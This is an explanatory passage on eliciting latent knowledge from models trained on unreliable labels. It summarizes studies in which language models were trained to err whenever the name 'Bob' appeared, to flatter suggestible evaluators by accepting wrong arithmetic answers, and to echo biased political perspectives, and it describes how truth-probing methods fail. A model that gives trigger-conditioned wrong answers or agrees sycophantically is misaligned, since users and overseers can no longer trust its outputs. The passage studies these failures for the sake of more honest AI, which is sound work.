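If everyone wrongly writes X and nothing in the data conflicts with it, a preference for compact explanations favors the falsehood, because "X is true" explains the labels more simply than "X is false, but everyone makes the same mistake". The predictor could then confidently give the false answer and still satisfy LawZero's definition of honesty. Contextualization would preserve X as only a claim, but it could not supply the missing observation that contradicts X.

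### Experiments with unreliable teachers

Researchers have tested, mostly with language models, whether a network retains the right answer after training on wrong ones. An early experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The models' own answers separated true from false statements much better without the name than with it, as measured by AUC. The best probe recovered 89% of that difference, and 75% on questions harder than its training questions.

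The models therefore retained information about the correct answer despite being trained on errors. But they still needed that information to answer correctly whenever Bob was absent. A vision network that learns only from labels never has to report a hidden person, so it may contain no information about that person for a probe to detect.

Harris and colleagues tried to use known differences between evaluators. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave larger rewards for agreeing with wrong answers. After training, the researchers asked the model for judgments with a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a setting that training had not included.

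The model trained with descriptions of the evaluator accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. With shuffled descriptions, the figure was 47.6%, so the model was using their content. But the results varied widely between runs, and three of the nine failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

The same approach could mean telling a vision network what each labeler could see, then asking for the label of someone who saw everything. The arithmetic test was easier because, for about half of the suggestibility levels used in training, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so training often rewarded the model for the truth. But labelers who see only the image never provide better labels for hidden people than for empty road.

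Harris and colleagues' other experiment had no unbiased training examples. They trained a model on political texts written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the perspective in each prompt. When they asked for unbiased text, 64.8% of responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the names. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so naming the perspectives prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased texts. The biases also pointed in opposite directions, which may have helped the model find a middle position, whereas mistakes about hidden people all point the same way.

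Other methods use no labels for the task. They search a model's activations for a pattern that behaves like truth, for example one that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods, along with probes trained on easier questions that do have labels. None was reliable under all the conditions tested.

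One difficulty is that something other than truth may be more prominent in the activations. When the prompt for a math problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, even though the question was which statements were factually correct. A belief that all labelers share could be similarly prominent.

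The methods also did poorly on rare cases. In one test, they had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only a probe trained on a separate, easier task exceeded an AUC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Hidden pedestrians are also rare in most driving data, so a method that learns almost entirely from ordinary frames may handle them just as badly.

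The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. On a mix of math problems and political value judgments, their scores were often about as extreme for the value judgments as for the math. A perception system needs to avoid this overconfidence when neither its camera nor its lidar shows what is behind a van.

Combining several probes or adding labeled examples from an easier task sometimes helped but did not solve these problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no correct answers to check them against. They could measure the errors in their own experiments only because they had the correct answers for a separate test set.
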